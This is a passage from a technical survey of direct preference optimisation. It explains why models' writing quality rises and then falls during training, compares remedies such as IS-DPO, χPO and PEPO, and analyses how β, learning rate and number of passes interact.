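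*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a parallel in steering, which changes a model's internal activations without training it. Stronger steering towards refusal raised refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests. The gap between the two rates was largest at intermediate strength and shrank with stronger steering. Preference training might have the same effect if it relies on one general tendency to refuse, but the falling over-refusal rates suggest that training can also teach a model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

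Preference training may also damage a quality that none of the pairs address. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports that DPO on Hausa data cut the model's false-refusal rate to 11%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt. But 94–95% of its refusals were in poor Hausa. Before DPO, 32% or 45% of its replies to harmful prompts, depending on the training data, were rated medium or high for language quality.

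There is even less direct evidence on long versus short answers. The closest test is HelpSteer2, where 45.3% of the verbosity pairs had a wider gap after coherence training than in the original model. Verbosity training left coherence almost unchanged, with 51.2% of the coherence pairs showing a wider gap. Verbosity in HelpSteer2 means the amount of detail, which is related to length but not the same, and training duration did not vary.

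A natural precaution is to include both kinds of pair in the same run. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes safety data in which, for harmless prompts, the chosen reply is a helpful answer and the rejected one is an unnecessary refusal. This gives the opposing preference its own gradient, but improving one preference may still worsen the other. When Chen, Shen and Tang split the rejected replies evenly between confrontation and giving in to the client, Qwen3 scored 42% for keeping to the goal and 58% for autonomy, nearly the same as when it was trained against confrontation alone. The original models seldom gave in to clients, so the extra pairs may have had little to correct.

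## How the quality of written answers rises and then falls

A model's own writing can get worse while its margins and rankings improve. In the experiments below, the win rate of ordinary DPO models usually rises early in preference training and then falls.

### Why success on fixed pairs can mislead

The answers in the preference pairs come from a different distribution than the answers the policy writes. In many datasets, other models wrote them. Even if the reference model wrote them, the policy moves away from the reference model as it trains, so the pairs resemble the policy's own answers less and less.

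The loss also leaves answers outside the pairs almost unconstrained. In their 2024 study of over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers to one prompt. The data contain two pairs, one preferring the first answer to the second and the other the reverse. The loss then depends only on the ratio of those two answers' probabilities. A policy that gives each a probability of 50% has the same loss as one that gives each a probability of one in a million and almost always writes the unrated third answer.

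They also trained a small network on a single preference pair to choose a path through a tree with three branches at each step. DPO, IPO and SLiC (a related method whose loss reaches zero once βΔ reaches 1) all moved a substantial share of probability to paths outside the data, mostly to a few of them. Training on one pair is an extreme case, and some movement of this kind is necessary because the best answer may not be in the data.

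Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trace the problem to a restraint that weakens during training. While the margin is small, the DPO loss is approximately

0.693 − βΔ/2 + β²Δ²/8.

The middle term rewards a wider gap, and the squared term limits it. If the current policy writes both answers in each pair, the gradient of the squared term is, on average, proportional to the gradient of the KL divergence, so the squared term acts as the KL penalty does in the original reward problem. With fixed answers, this holds only near the start of training.

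This is because Δ compares the changes in two answers, so it stays at zero if both become a thousand times less likely. All the answers in a fixed dataset can therefore lose probability together without raising the squared term, no matter which other answers gain it. Fresh answers prevent this because the policy now writes the answers that gained probability, so they appear in the new pairs.

### The founding experiment

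Rafailov and colleagues measured the effect using a dataset of 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They first fine-tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to write summaries. They then trained each model for one epoch with DPO, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of β for each method. Finally, they used GPT-4 Turbo to compare the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

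The win rate of the models' summaries rose and then fell as KL divergence from the reference model increased. The same happened during training in runs with a small β, which constrained the model only loosely. Most of these runs did best after about 25% of the epoch, then declined as KL divergence kept growing.

A quarter of the epoch is only about 180 updates of 128 pairs each, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. The researchers tested only a few checkpoints per run, so the peak could be somewhat earlier or later. A win rate near 50% measured on 256 posts also has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The evidence is therefore stronger for the rise and fall, which recurred across losses and model sizes, than for the exact position of the peak. DPO and SLiC also produced a rise and fall with Gemma 2 2B on the Helpful and Harmless data.

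The results for SLiC suggest that widening the gaps on solved pairs is not the whole cause of the decline. In SLiC, a pair stops contributing to the update once its margin reaches 1/β, yet SLiC declined much as DPO did. However, with a β of 0.01 the cut-off would be a margin of 100, which many pairs may never reach. IPO, which narrows margins that exceed its target, was less prone to decline and generally stayed closer to the reference model. With the largest Pythia model, IPO declined little or not at all.

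The researchers also plotted win rate against the average fall in the log-probability of held-out chosen answers. Win rate again rose with moderate falls and dropped with large ones, which fits the argument that some likelihood displacement is harmless or even necessary.

### A formula for the curve

The study fitted these results with a formula from the earlier work on reward models. In notation that keeps its constants distinct from DPO's β, it is

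R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are positive constants. R stands for the quality of the answers, with win rate taking the place of the "gold" reward in the original work. Because R is zero when d approaches zero, it is easiest to read as the gain over the starting model.

To find the peak, set the slope to zero. The slope is a − b log d − b, so the peak is at log d = a/b − 1, or

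d* = exp(a/b − 1).

The point d* is a maximum because the slope keeps falling as d grows. Substituting d* into the formula gives a peak height of b · d*. For example, if a = 0.10 and b = 0.05, the peak is at d = 2.7 (a KL divergence of 7.4) and its height is 0.14.

If u is the distance as a fraction of the best distance, d*, then the gain as a fraction of its peak is u(1 − log u), whatever the constants. Training achieves 85% of the possible gain if it stops at half the best distance, but only 61% if it goes to twice that distance. At 2.7 times the best distance, where the KL divergence is 7.4 times its value at the peak, no gain remains. If the formula is right, going too far by some factor loses more of the gain than stopping short by the same factor.

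The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the data support a rise and then a fall, but not this formula in particular. The constants also depend on the model and the data, so developers cannot use the formula to predict the peak for a new model without first measuring part of the curve.

### Model size, length and reward accuracy

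Smaller models declined sooner. With the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia moved much further from the reference model than the larger models did, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately. The largest model was the least prone to decline. These models are all small by current standards, but later experiments, described below, found the decline in newer and larger models too.

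One possible cause is that people often prefer longer answers, so a model can learn to write at length instead of writing well. Rafailov and colleagues tested how well an answer's length alone predicted the change in its log-probability between the reference model and the trained model. Length predicted the change much better for the smallest model than for the larger ones, and better for models that had stayed close to the reference model. They suggest that a model relies more on simple features of the data when it has limited capacity or is kept close to the reference model.

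However, length cannot explain the whole decline. The 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate still rose and then fell when its training included a length penalty, and the fall may have been worse. The penalty did improve length-corrected win rates.

Reward accuracy did not help identify the best models. It had little or no correlation with win rate for DPO and SLiC. For IPO the two were weakly correlated, but only because larger models both fitted the pairs better and wrote better summaries. IPO models of the same size showed no visible relation. Training loss was equally uninformative, so a developer who picked the run with the best training figures could easily get a model that writes poorly.

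### When ranking accuracy and win rate diverge

Ranking accuracy does follow win rate for a while, as in the Pythia 2.8B run described at the start. Chen and colleagues plotted both against how far the model's weights had moved from their starting point. The two rose together near that point and moved in opposite directions further away.

The prompts used to measure win rates came from the training data, so unfamiliar questions cannot explain the decline. Chen and colleagues speculate that increasing the margin too much damages the general writing ability the model learned in its original training.

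They tested the role of distance in a second way, by changing how much the reference model counts. Their modified loss is

−log σ(β[G − γG₀]),

where G is the policy's log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected answers and G₀ is the reference model's. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting it to 0 removes the reference model. A smaller γ makes wrong rankings easier to correct. For a pair that the reference model misranks by 20, with β = 0.1, the ranking becomes right at a loss of 0.127 when γ is 1 and at 0.313 when γ is 0.5.

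They trained Pythia 2.8B with nine values of γ from 0 to 2 and compared the best model from each run. Higher ranking accuracy went with a higher win rate among models that stayed close to their starting point, but with a lower win rate among those that moved further from it. Both experiments used the same base model and dataset, so they are not fully independent.

### Giving outdated pairs less weight

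If the pairs become unrepresentative as the policy moves, one remedy is to give each pair a weight that reflects how likely the current policy is to write its answers. Nguyen and colleagues call their version IS-DPO, after importance sampling, the statistical technique it uses. It multiplies the loss on each pair by

w = [π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] · [π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)].

This gives the same result as sampling both answers from the current policy, when averaged over enough answers from the reference model. A cap on w prevents a few pairs from dominating the update.

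In the example pair from the start of this account, the chosen answer lost 5 in log-probability and the rejected answer lost 8, so w is e⁻¹³, or about two in a million, and the pair has almost no further influence. In the better outcome, where the chosen answer gained 1 and the rejected one lost 2, w is 0.37. IS-DPO therefore largely stops training on pairs whose answers have become much less likely under the policy.

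Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on the Reddit summaries for two epochs, using a single "gold" reward model both to label the pairs and to judge the results. With β = 0.01, DPO, DPO with a likelihood term and DPO with a length penalty all peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined. IS-DPO did not decline, and its KL divergence levelled off at about 30 (d ≈ 5.5). With β = 0.1, IS-DPO moved further from the reference model than the other methods and reached a higher win rate, so it did more than keep the policy close to the reference model.

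After one epoch with β = 0.05, the results on conversation data were less clear. The first two columns give win rates against the chosen answers on the Helpful and Harmless data, according to two judges.

| Method | GPT-4 as judge | Reward model as judge | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1% | 81.8% | 5.8% | 5.39 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 66.5% | 81.5% | 5.8% | 5.29 |
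| DPO with length penalty | 58.0% | 83.9% | 3.7% | 5.24 |
| χPO | 67.2% | 81.3% | 6.9% | 5.09 |
| IS-DPO | 74.0% | 84.6% | 6.3% | 5.44 |

IS-DPO beat DPO by about 3 percentage points with both judges. It led by half a point on AlpacaEval 2, which could easily be chance with only 805 prompts. The length penalty came second according to the reward model and last according to GPT-4, which shows how much a win rate can depend on the judge.

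Reweighting can reduce the influence of answers the policy no longer writes, but it cannot supply the answers the policy now writes instead. Nguyen and colleagues consider this limit partly an advantage, because the method makes no update where it has no data.

### A stronger penalty for unfamiliar answers

χPO changes the penalty itself. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to stop a policy from staking almost everything on an answer for which it has little evidence. Let t again be an answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. DPO's margin is the difference in log t between the two answers. χPO replaces log t with

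t + log t,

which amounts to adding a second penalty, the χ² divergence, that grows with the square of t.

The extra term matters most when t is large. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the optimal policy under the KL penalty can make an answer up to about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times more likely than before. Under χPO's penalty, the limit is about 11 times, to within a constant factor.

In a small example from the paper, a prompt has four possible answers, A to D. A is known to be worth 0.5 and D to be worth 0. One of B and C is known to be worth 1 and the other 0, and in fact B is the good one. The reference model rarely writes B or C, so about one in eight datasets of ten pairs contains neither. Such a dataset provides no evidence about which of the two is better, and training may wrongly settle on C. With β = 0.1, the optimal policies under the mistaken belief that C is the good answer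 are as follows.

| Answer | True reward | Reference model | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 50% | 6.3% | 72.3% |
| B | 1 | 5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| C | 0 | 5% | 93.7% | 25.9% |
| D | 0 | 40% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| Average true reward | | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

DPO gives 94% of its probability to a worthless answer that never appeared in the data. It also makes A, the best answer in the data, less likely, so the example reproduces likelihood displacement too. χPO starts from the same error but gives the worthless answer much less probability.

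A larger β would also help here. At β = 0.5, DPO's average reward is 0.33. Huang and colleagues therefore extend the example so that no β works for DPO. Small values lead to over-optimisation, and large values keep the policy too close to the reference model.

They also prove a general guarantee that compares χPO with any other policy. It depends on C, the average over the other policy's answers of each answer's probability under that policy divided by its probability under the reference model. A higher C means that the data cover the policy less well. In the example, C is 2 for a policy that always writes A and 20 for one that always writes B. With n pairs and a suitable β, χPO falls short of the other policy by at most a constant times √(C/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. It therefore does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. Guarantees for DPO depend instead on the worst-covered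 policy that the model could represent.

The guarantee assumes that the reference model wrote the answers in the pairs and that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. The ideal β depends on C, which developers do not know. The constant also grows exponentially with the range of rewards, including a factor of about 7 when rewards range from 0 to 1 and about 22,000 when they range from 0 to 5.

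In experiments, χPO has been better at preventing decline than at improving the best result. In the four-epoch Reddit test described earlier, χPO declined far less than DPO. Of the methods compared with IS-DPO, only χPO avoided the decline at β = 0.01. On the Helpful and Harmless data, however, GPT-4 rated it below ordinary DPO.

### Requiring several models to agree

Many preference datasets break χPO's assumption about who wrote the answers. UltraFeedback, for example, contains answers from many models, including GPT-4, and outsiders cannot compute the probabilities that GPT-4 assigned to its answers. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that does not need those probabilities.

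Their method, PEPO, splits the pairs into separate parts and trains a small adapter on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. The combined model gives each possible next token the lowest probability any adapted model gives it, then rescales the results to sum to one. For example, if two models give one token 40% and 2%, and another 30% and 25%, the tokens count as 2% and 25% before rescaling. So a preference that only one model learned, perhaps from a few odd pairs, has little effect.

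The guarantee resembles χPO's but covers only the tabular case, where there are finitely many prompts and answers and the model learns about each separately. The bound on the shortfall grows in proportion to the number of possible answers, which is astronomically large for ordinary text. The theorem also requires more models than anyone used in practice. For one prompt with 20 possible answers and 95% confidence, its formula gives 32 models, but when Barla and colleagues simulated a problem of that size, three worked best. The guarantee supports the idea behind PEPO, but the evidence for using it on language models comes from the experiments.

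In those experiments, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. Barla and colleagues report this for every base model they tried, from 7 to 34 billion parameters. With two or three adapters, PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off. More adapters made the 7-billion-parameter models worse, because each adapter had fewer pairs to learn from. The table gives each method's win rate against the starting model at that method's best epoch.

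| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with likelihood term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

PEPO's lead is several times the standard error of about 1.5 points. Each method was evaluated at its best epoch, so avoiding a late decline cannot be the only reason for the lead. But the figures come from one training run per method, with Llama 3 70B as the only judge.

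PEPO also has practical drawbacks. It produces a set of adapters instead of a single model, so developers cannot easily train the result further. Its token-by-token rule approximates the exact method, which draws whole answers and rejects most of them. As training continued, the exact method needed about 80 hours to answer the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, compared with about an hour and a quarter for the approximation.

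Barla and colleagues argue that stopping DPO early is no substitute, because developers cannot observe win rate during training and the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss did not write the best answers. The evidence supports the second point well, but the first seems too strong. They judged a checkpoint after every epoch, and generating and judging PEPO's answers took about 30 minutes on a newer processor. Developers who can spare this time can stop training when win rate peaks.

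### What fresh answers change

The most direct remedy is to replace the fixed pairs. In online DPO, the current policy writes two answers to each prompt, a reward model or another judge picks the better one, and the policy trains on that pair before writing new ones. As explained above, this makes the squared term act as a KL penalty again. If the policy drifts towards poor answers, those answers also appear in the pairs, and the judge can rank them lower.

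Fresh answers reduce over-optimisation but don't remove it. Nguyen and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Tang and colleagues, in which quality declined at high KL divergence with both online and fixed data, but less with online data. Differences in the coverage or quality of the fixed data did not convincingly explain the gap. Nguyen and colleagues attribute it to the weakened restraint, which they support with a small test on a problem with four possible answers. They compared the gradient of the squared term with that of the true KL divergence. With fixed data, the two gradients agreed when β was large, but agreement fell quickly as β shrank, and at the smallest values they could point in opposite directions. With importance weights, they agreed throughout. The test shows that the restraint can fail in this way, but not how much of the decline in language models comes from this failure.

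The answers in the preference pairs also have to be regenerated as the model changes. In the refusal experiment described earlier, each model had generated both replies in its own pairs, but only once, before training began, and refusal rates still collapsed. Chen and colleagues suggest watching for the point where win rate and ranking accuracy diverge and adding newly generated answers then, which would take less compute than generating them throughout training.

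Online training brings back the repeated sampling and, usually, the separate reward model that DPO was designed to avoid. The policy can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, as in the older form of over-optimisation. The newly sampled answers also cover only what the policy already tends to write. Barla and colleagues point out that common online methods do not deliberately seek feedback on answers whose quality is uncertain, where it would be most informative.

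It is still unclear how much of the benefit of fresh answers can be recovered by methods that use less compute than online training. IS-DPO imitates online training, but Nguyen and colleagues compared it only with methods that use fixed data. A direct test would train the same model with DPO, IS-DPO and online DPO, use the same reward model to label all the pairs, and compare win rates at equal KL divergence.

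## How training length, learning rate and β trade off

How far DPO training goes depends largely on β, the learning rate, the number of pairs and the number of passes over them. The learning rate, η, scales every update. The number of pairs, the number of passes and the batch size (how many pairs go into one update) determine the number of steps. For example, 100,000 pairs seen twice in batches of 100 make 2,000 steps.

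### What can stand in for what

Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, a small step on one pair widens its margin Δ by about ηβσ(−βΔ)g², where g is the length of the margin's gradient. Since σ(−βΔ) starts at one half, the margin after N early steps is about ½ηβg²N. Doubling the learning rate, β or the number of steps therefore has about the same effect on the margin early in training.

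That changes once the margin is large enough for the gradient weight to fade. If g stays constant and the model trains on one pair alone, adding up the steps gives

βΔ + e^(βΔ) − 1 = ηN · β²g².

The learning rate and the number of steps appear only as the product ηN, so halving one and doubling the other leads to the same margin. A larger β makes the early steps bigger but also makes the weight fade at a smaller margin. If a given ηN produces a margin of 10 at β = 0.1, it produces 6.3 at β = 0.05, 11.3 at 0.2, 9.3 at 0.4 and 6.4 at 0.8.

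Real runs follow this only loosely, because the gradient changes as the model does, pairs affect one another, and a learning rate that is too high can wreck a model that many small steps would have improved. Extra passes over the data and extra pairs both add steps, but a second pass adds no new information about what people prefer, and the pairs it revisits already have wide margins and low weights.

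### Why a smaller β can mean less movement

The usual reading of β as a penalty suggests that a smaller value lets the model move further from the reference model. Kruzhilov shows that at a fixed learning rate this holds only above a certain β. The analysis assumes that training on a pair effectively stops when its gradient weight falls to a threshold τ, which stands for the combined effect of noise in the updates, a decaying learning rate and the end of the run. Setting βσ(−βΔ) equal to τ and solving for the margin gives

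Δ* = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1), for β above 2τ.

If β is 2τ or less, the weight starts at or below the threshold, so the margin should not grow. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. As β increases beyond 2τ, the final margin rises steeply, peaks at about 0.28/τ when β ≈ 4.6τ, and then declines.

With τ = 0.0006, the formula predicts no movement at β = 0.001, then margins of about 424 at 0.002, 275 at 0.01 and 51 at 0.1. The threshold also depends on the learning rate. In this analysis, doubling the learning rate halves τ, which halves the β that gives the largest margin and doubles that margin. A β that barely trains the model at one learning rate can therefore give the largest margin at another.

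Kruzhilov tested the prediction by training Qwen3 4B on HelpSteer3 for six passes, using plain gradient descent, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 14 values of β. The table compares some of the results with the formula at τ = 0.0006. The measured figures are for held-out pairs, at the point in each run where the model best separated chosen from rejected answers. The KL divergence is per token, so a value of 1 adds up to about 200 over a 200-token answer.

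| β | Predicted margin | Measured average margin | KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0 | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 461 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.005 | 398 | 120 | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.02 | 174 | 45 | 0.29 |
| 0.075 | 64 | 22 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 12 | 0.01 |

The measured margins clearly rise and then fall, and most of the runs were repeated with several random seeds. Around and above the peak, the measured margins are mostly a quarter to a third of those predicted. This gap is not surprising, because the formula describes a single pair trained until it stops, while the measurements average over pairs the model never trained on. The position of the peak is not independent evidence for the formula, because Kruzhilov estimated τ from it.

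The dead zone, where β is supposedly too small for the model to move, is less convincing. At β = 0.001, where the formula predicts no movement, the model moved further in KL divergence than it did at β = 0.02. Between the two smallest values, the margin grew roughly in proportion to β, as one would expect if those runs had ended too early. A very small β probably slows training rather than preventing it.

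In either case, β alone is not enough to tell how far a model has moved. The runs at β = 0.002 and β = 0.005 ended with almost the same margin and the same KL divergence.

### Equal losses, different models

The DPO loss depends on β and the margin only through their product. A margin of 100 at β = 0.01 and a margin of 50 at β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313, although the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities has widened twice as much in the first case.

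Such coincidences are easy to produce. If two runs have the same product ηβ, the condition for stopping is the same function of βΔ in both. The run with the larger β meets it first and slows down, and the other catches up. The two runs then have the same loss but different margins. Kruzhilov trained four such pairs of runs with plain gradient descent and recorded these results after six passes.

| Data and model | β | Learning rate | Validation loss | KL per token |
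|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Qwen3 4B | 0.01 | 10 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.521 | 0.81 |
| | 0.02 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.522 | 0.28 |
| UltraFeedback, Ministral 3B | 0.01 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.662 | 0.72 |
| | 0.03 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.659 | 0.12 |
| HelpSteer3, Qwen3 4B | 0.05 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.583 | 0.085 |
| | 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.585 | 0.008 |
| Helpful and Harmless, Qwen2.5 3B | 0.005 | 30 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.661 | 4.06 |
| | 0.015 | 10 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.659 | 1.33 |

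For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so doubling the margin should roughly quadruple the divergence and tripling the margin should multiply it by about nine. The first two comparisons come fairly close, with ratios of about 3 to 4 and 6 to 8 over most of training. The tenfold ratio on HelpSteer3 is less reliable, because the larger-β model had hardly changed and one early estimate of its KL divergence was slightly negative. On the Helpful and Harmless data, the losses differed by up to 0.03 early in training and converged only at the end.

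The first UltraFeedback model, which had moved further, also wrote worse answers. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 48.6%, compared with 62.4% for the second model, averaged over four runs each. The validation loss did not reflect this difference.

Kruzhilov proposes a rescaled loss that separates such runs:

(1/β) · log((1 + e^(−βΔ))/2).

The rescaled loss has the same minimum as the DPO loss, but it starts at zero for every β, and its gradient weight is σ(−βΔ) without the extra factor of β. The rescaling isn't meant to produce better models. With the learning rate adjusted to match, it gave win rates of 49.4% and 63.4%, about the same as before. But the training losses no longer coincided, ending at −17.5 for β = 0.01 and −9.0 for β = 0.02 in a three-pass version of the experiment.

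A developer who chose the settings with the lower of these losses would have ended up with the model that wrote worse. The rescaled loss shows that one run has widened its margins much more than another, but not whether the extra widening improved the model.

### What adaptive optimisers change

Most developers train language models with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each parameter's average gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's usual size. β multiplies both quantities, so it would cancel exactly if AdamW didn't add a tiny constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. Kruzhilov calculates that for Qwen3 4B on UltraFeedback, this constant halves the update when β is about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ at the start of training, and only at still smaller values later, all far below the usual range of 0.01 to 0.2.

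With AdamW and ordinary settings, β has little direct effect on step size. It still determines how wide a pair's margin must be before that pair's weight in the gradient fades, so a smaller β tends to let the model move further from the reference model, as is usually assumed. The dead zone, where the model barely moves, appears only when β is extremely small. In six-pass runs with AdamW, models trained with β at or below 10⁻⁶ stayed near the reference model, while one trained at 10⁻³ clearly learned.

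Comparing losses is still a problem, because the difficulty comes from the loss formula, not the optimiser. However, keeping ηβ constant no longer makes two runs take similar steps.

In *Harnessing Negative Signals*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tried to compare values of β on equal terms by choosing learning rates meant to make the first updates similar in size. They trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on 53,000 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect solution, and measured accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems.

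| β | Learning rate | Best accuracy | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ | 80.9% | collapsed |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ | 80.3% | stable |
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁸ | 78.3% | stable |

During the collapse, accuracy fell, the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers dropped sharply, and the updates grew. Xu and colleagues conclude that a larger β makes training more stable but limits how good the model can get.

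The learning rates keep ηβ constant, which would make the steps equal under plain gradient descent, but the researchers used AdamW. Kruzhilov's analysis implies that the steps should then scale with the learning rate and differ by a factor of up to 100. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' report of similar updates, unless they measured the gradient before AdamW rescaled it. The collapse at β = 0.001 may therefore be due as much to the high learning rate as to the low β.

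Their second test avoids this problem. They tried several learning rates at β = 0.001 and β = 0.01, and 2 × 10⁻⁷ worked best for both. At that rate, accuracy peaked at 82.3% after 1,000 steps with the smaller β and at 81.2% after 1,600 steps with the larger one. Since a full pass took only about 1,650 steps, the run with the larger β may not have finished improving. The 1.1-point difference is also small. The β = 0.001 model scored 81.3%, one point lower, when the researchers retested it with more samples per problem and different software. It is plausible that a large β limits the best result, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

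In the same study, Xu and colleagues tried a loss without β or a reference model, which raises the chosen answer's average log-probability per token and lowers the rejected one's. Changing the learning rate alone made a large difference. At 10⁻⁶, accuracy peaked at about 80.8% and then collapsed, while at 2 × 10⁻⁷ it reached 81.7%. Reducing the weight on the rejected answer to 0.8 prevented the collapse at the higher rate, and accuracy again reached 81.7%.

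### How developers choose the settings

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, treats the amount of preference training as something to tune. The developers trained models on different numbers of pairs, with chosen answers from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and rejected answers from a very small one, Qwen3 0.6B. Scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, then fell or stopped improving. Scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had not yet levelled off when the other two began to drop.

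The best amount of training thus depended on the task, and training beyond it made results worse, as in the hump-shaped curves for summaries. The developers therefore tried a range of learning rates (η in the formula above) and dataset sizes (N, for a single pass). They chose among the resulting models by their scores on a development set. For the chat models, they also read sample answers and weighed scores against length.

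The final Olmo 3 models trained for one epoch on 150,000 to 260,000 pairs, with β = 5. AlpacaEval scores had stopped improving at 100,000 pairs, but that doesn't conflict with the use of larger datasets. The chat models' final data also included other kinds of pairs, and the developers tuned the learning rate along with the dataset size.

Any single setting is a compromise between tasks. Preference training raised the 32-billion-parameter chat model's AlpacaEval score from 42.2% to 69.7% and its AIME 2024 score from 12.7% to 35.2%, but lowered its average on safety tests from 92.1% to 88.9%. The choice of pairs may explain the loss in safety just as well as the amount of training does.

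A β of 5 looks extreme beside the 0.1 in most of the experiments described so far, but the two numbers multiply different quantities. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), which uses the same β for an earlier Olmo model, describes the length-normalised loss that goes with it. Like SimPO, this loss divides by each answer's number of tokens, but it keeps the reference model:

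−log σ(β[(log π(y⁺|x) − log π₀(y⁺|x))/|y⁺| − (log π(y⁻|x) − log π₀(y⁻|x))/|y⁻|]).

If both answers have 50 tokens, β = 5 here is the same as β = 0.1 in ordinary DPO, and if both have 500 tokens, it is the same as β = 0.01. If the two answers differ in length, no β in ordinary DPO gives the same loss.

The worked pair from the start of this account shows how large the difference can be. The chosen answer lost 5 in log-probability and the rejected one lost 8, giving an ordinary loss of 0.554. If both answers have 40 tokens, the length-normalised loss with β = 5 is 0.523, so training still appears to be going well. If the chosen answer has 40 tokens but the rejected one has 80, the rejected answer's log-probability falls less per token than the chosen answer's. The normalised margin is then negative, and the loss is 0.758, above the starting value of 0.693.

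Values of β well above 1 are common with this loss. In *GroupDPO*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) tried values from 2 to 15 at a fixed learning rate of 10⁻⁶, using losses that compare several good and bad answers to a prompt at once. They also found that the useful length of a run depends on the rest of the loss. Several of their methods collapsed after initial gains, but improved steadily with an added likelihood term for the good answers.

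Other developers fix the length of the run and tune the other settings. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) used 1,000 steps of 128 pairs for every run. It varied the learning rate and β, as Mahadik and colleagues did in their Qwen3 grid, and chose the settings by their results on separate benchmarks. A fixed length is safe only if developers tune the learning rate, because the same number of steps can be too many at one learning rate and too few at another.

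Developers in this line of open models used to train for more epochs. The first *OLMo* (2024) report describes three epochs of DPO with β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. By the end of that year, *Tulu 3* (2024), a set of training recipes for open models, used one epoch of length-normalised DPO, the only variant its developers tried that improved on their starting checkpoint overall. They also found that too little training gave worse results. For the 70-billion-parameter model, learning rates of 2 × 10⁻⁷ or 5 × 10⁻⁷, depending on the data, did better than a lower one. The loss and the data also changed, so the move from three epochs to one isn't direct evidence that longer training did harm.

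### Repeated passes over the same pairs

In a single pass, the model sees each pair only once, so repetition can't explain a decline like the one in the Olmo 3 sweep. Further passes can still add to the damage.

The model kept moving away from the reference model in Kruzhilov's six-pass runs even after the validation loss had stopped improving. In the UltraFeedback run with β = 0.01, the validation loss fell from 0.554 after the first pass to 0.522 after the fourth, then barely changed. KL divergence from the reference model rose from 0.48 to 0.71 per token between those passes and reached 0.81 after the sixth. The last two passes therefore increased the divergence by about 15%, with almost no gain on unseen pairs.

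On the Helpful and Harmless data, which have noisier labels, the loss itself eventually rose. With β = 0.005, it was 0.642 after one pass, 0.634 after two and 0.661 after six, while KL divergence rose from 2.3 to 4.1. This looks like ordinary overfitting, in addition to the model's continued movement away from the reference model. At β = 0.015 and a third of the learning rate, the loss was lowest after the fourth pass instead of the second, so the number of passes before the loss starts to rise depends on the other settings.

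On some tasks, many passes do no visible harm. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. The best DPO checkpoints came after five to nine passes, and changing the learning rate or β barely changed accuracy. But the model had only two possible answers, and the correct one was always the chosen one, so any probability the wrong answer lost went to the right one, unlike in open-ended writing.

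Feng and Yang also compared new data with repetition, but only in supervised training. In about 14 minutes, two passes over 283,000 examples gave 86.8% accuracy, and ten passes over 28,300 gave 83.3%. The first run processed twice as many examples in that time, so repetition may explain only part of the difference.

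## How overtraining is detected in practice

Training software logs the loss, the reward accuracy, the average margin and the log-probabilities of both answers with almost no extra work, because it already computes them for every update. These metrics all describe fixed pairs, and they can keep improving after the model's own writing has started to get worse. Measuring or judging answers the model writes freely takes more work.

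### Signals from the preference pairs

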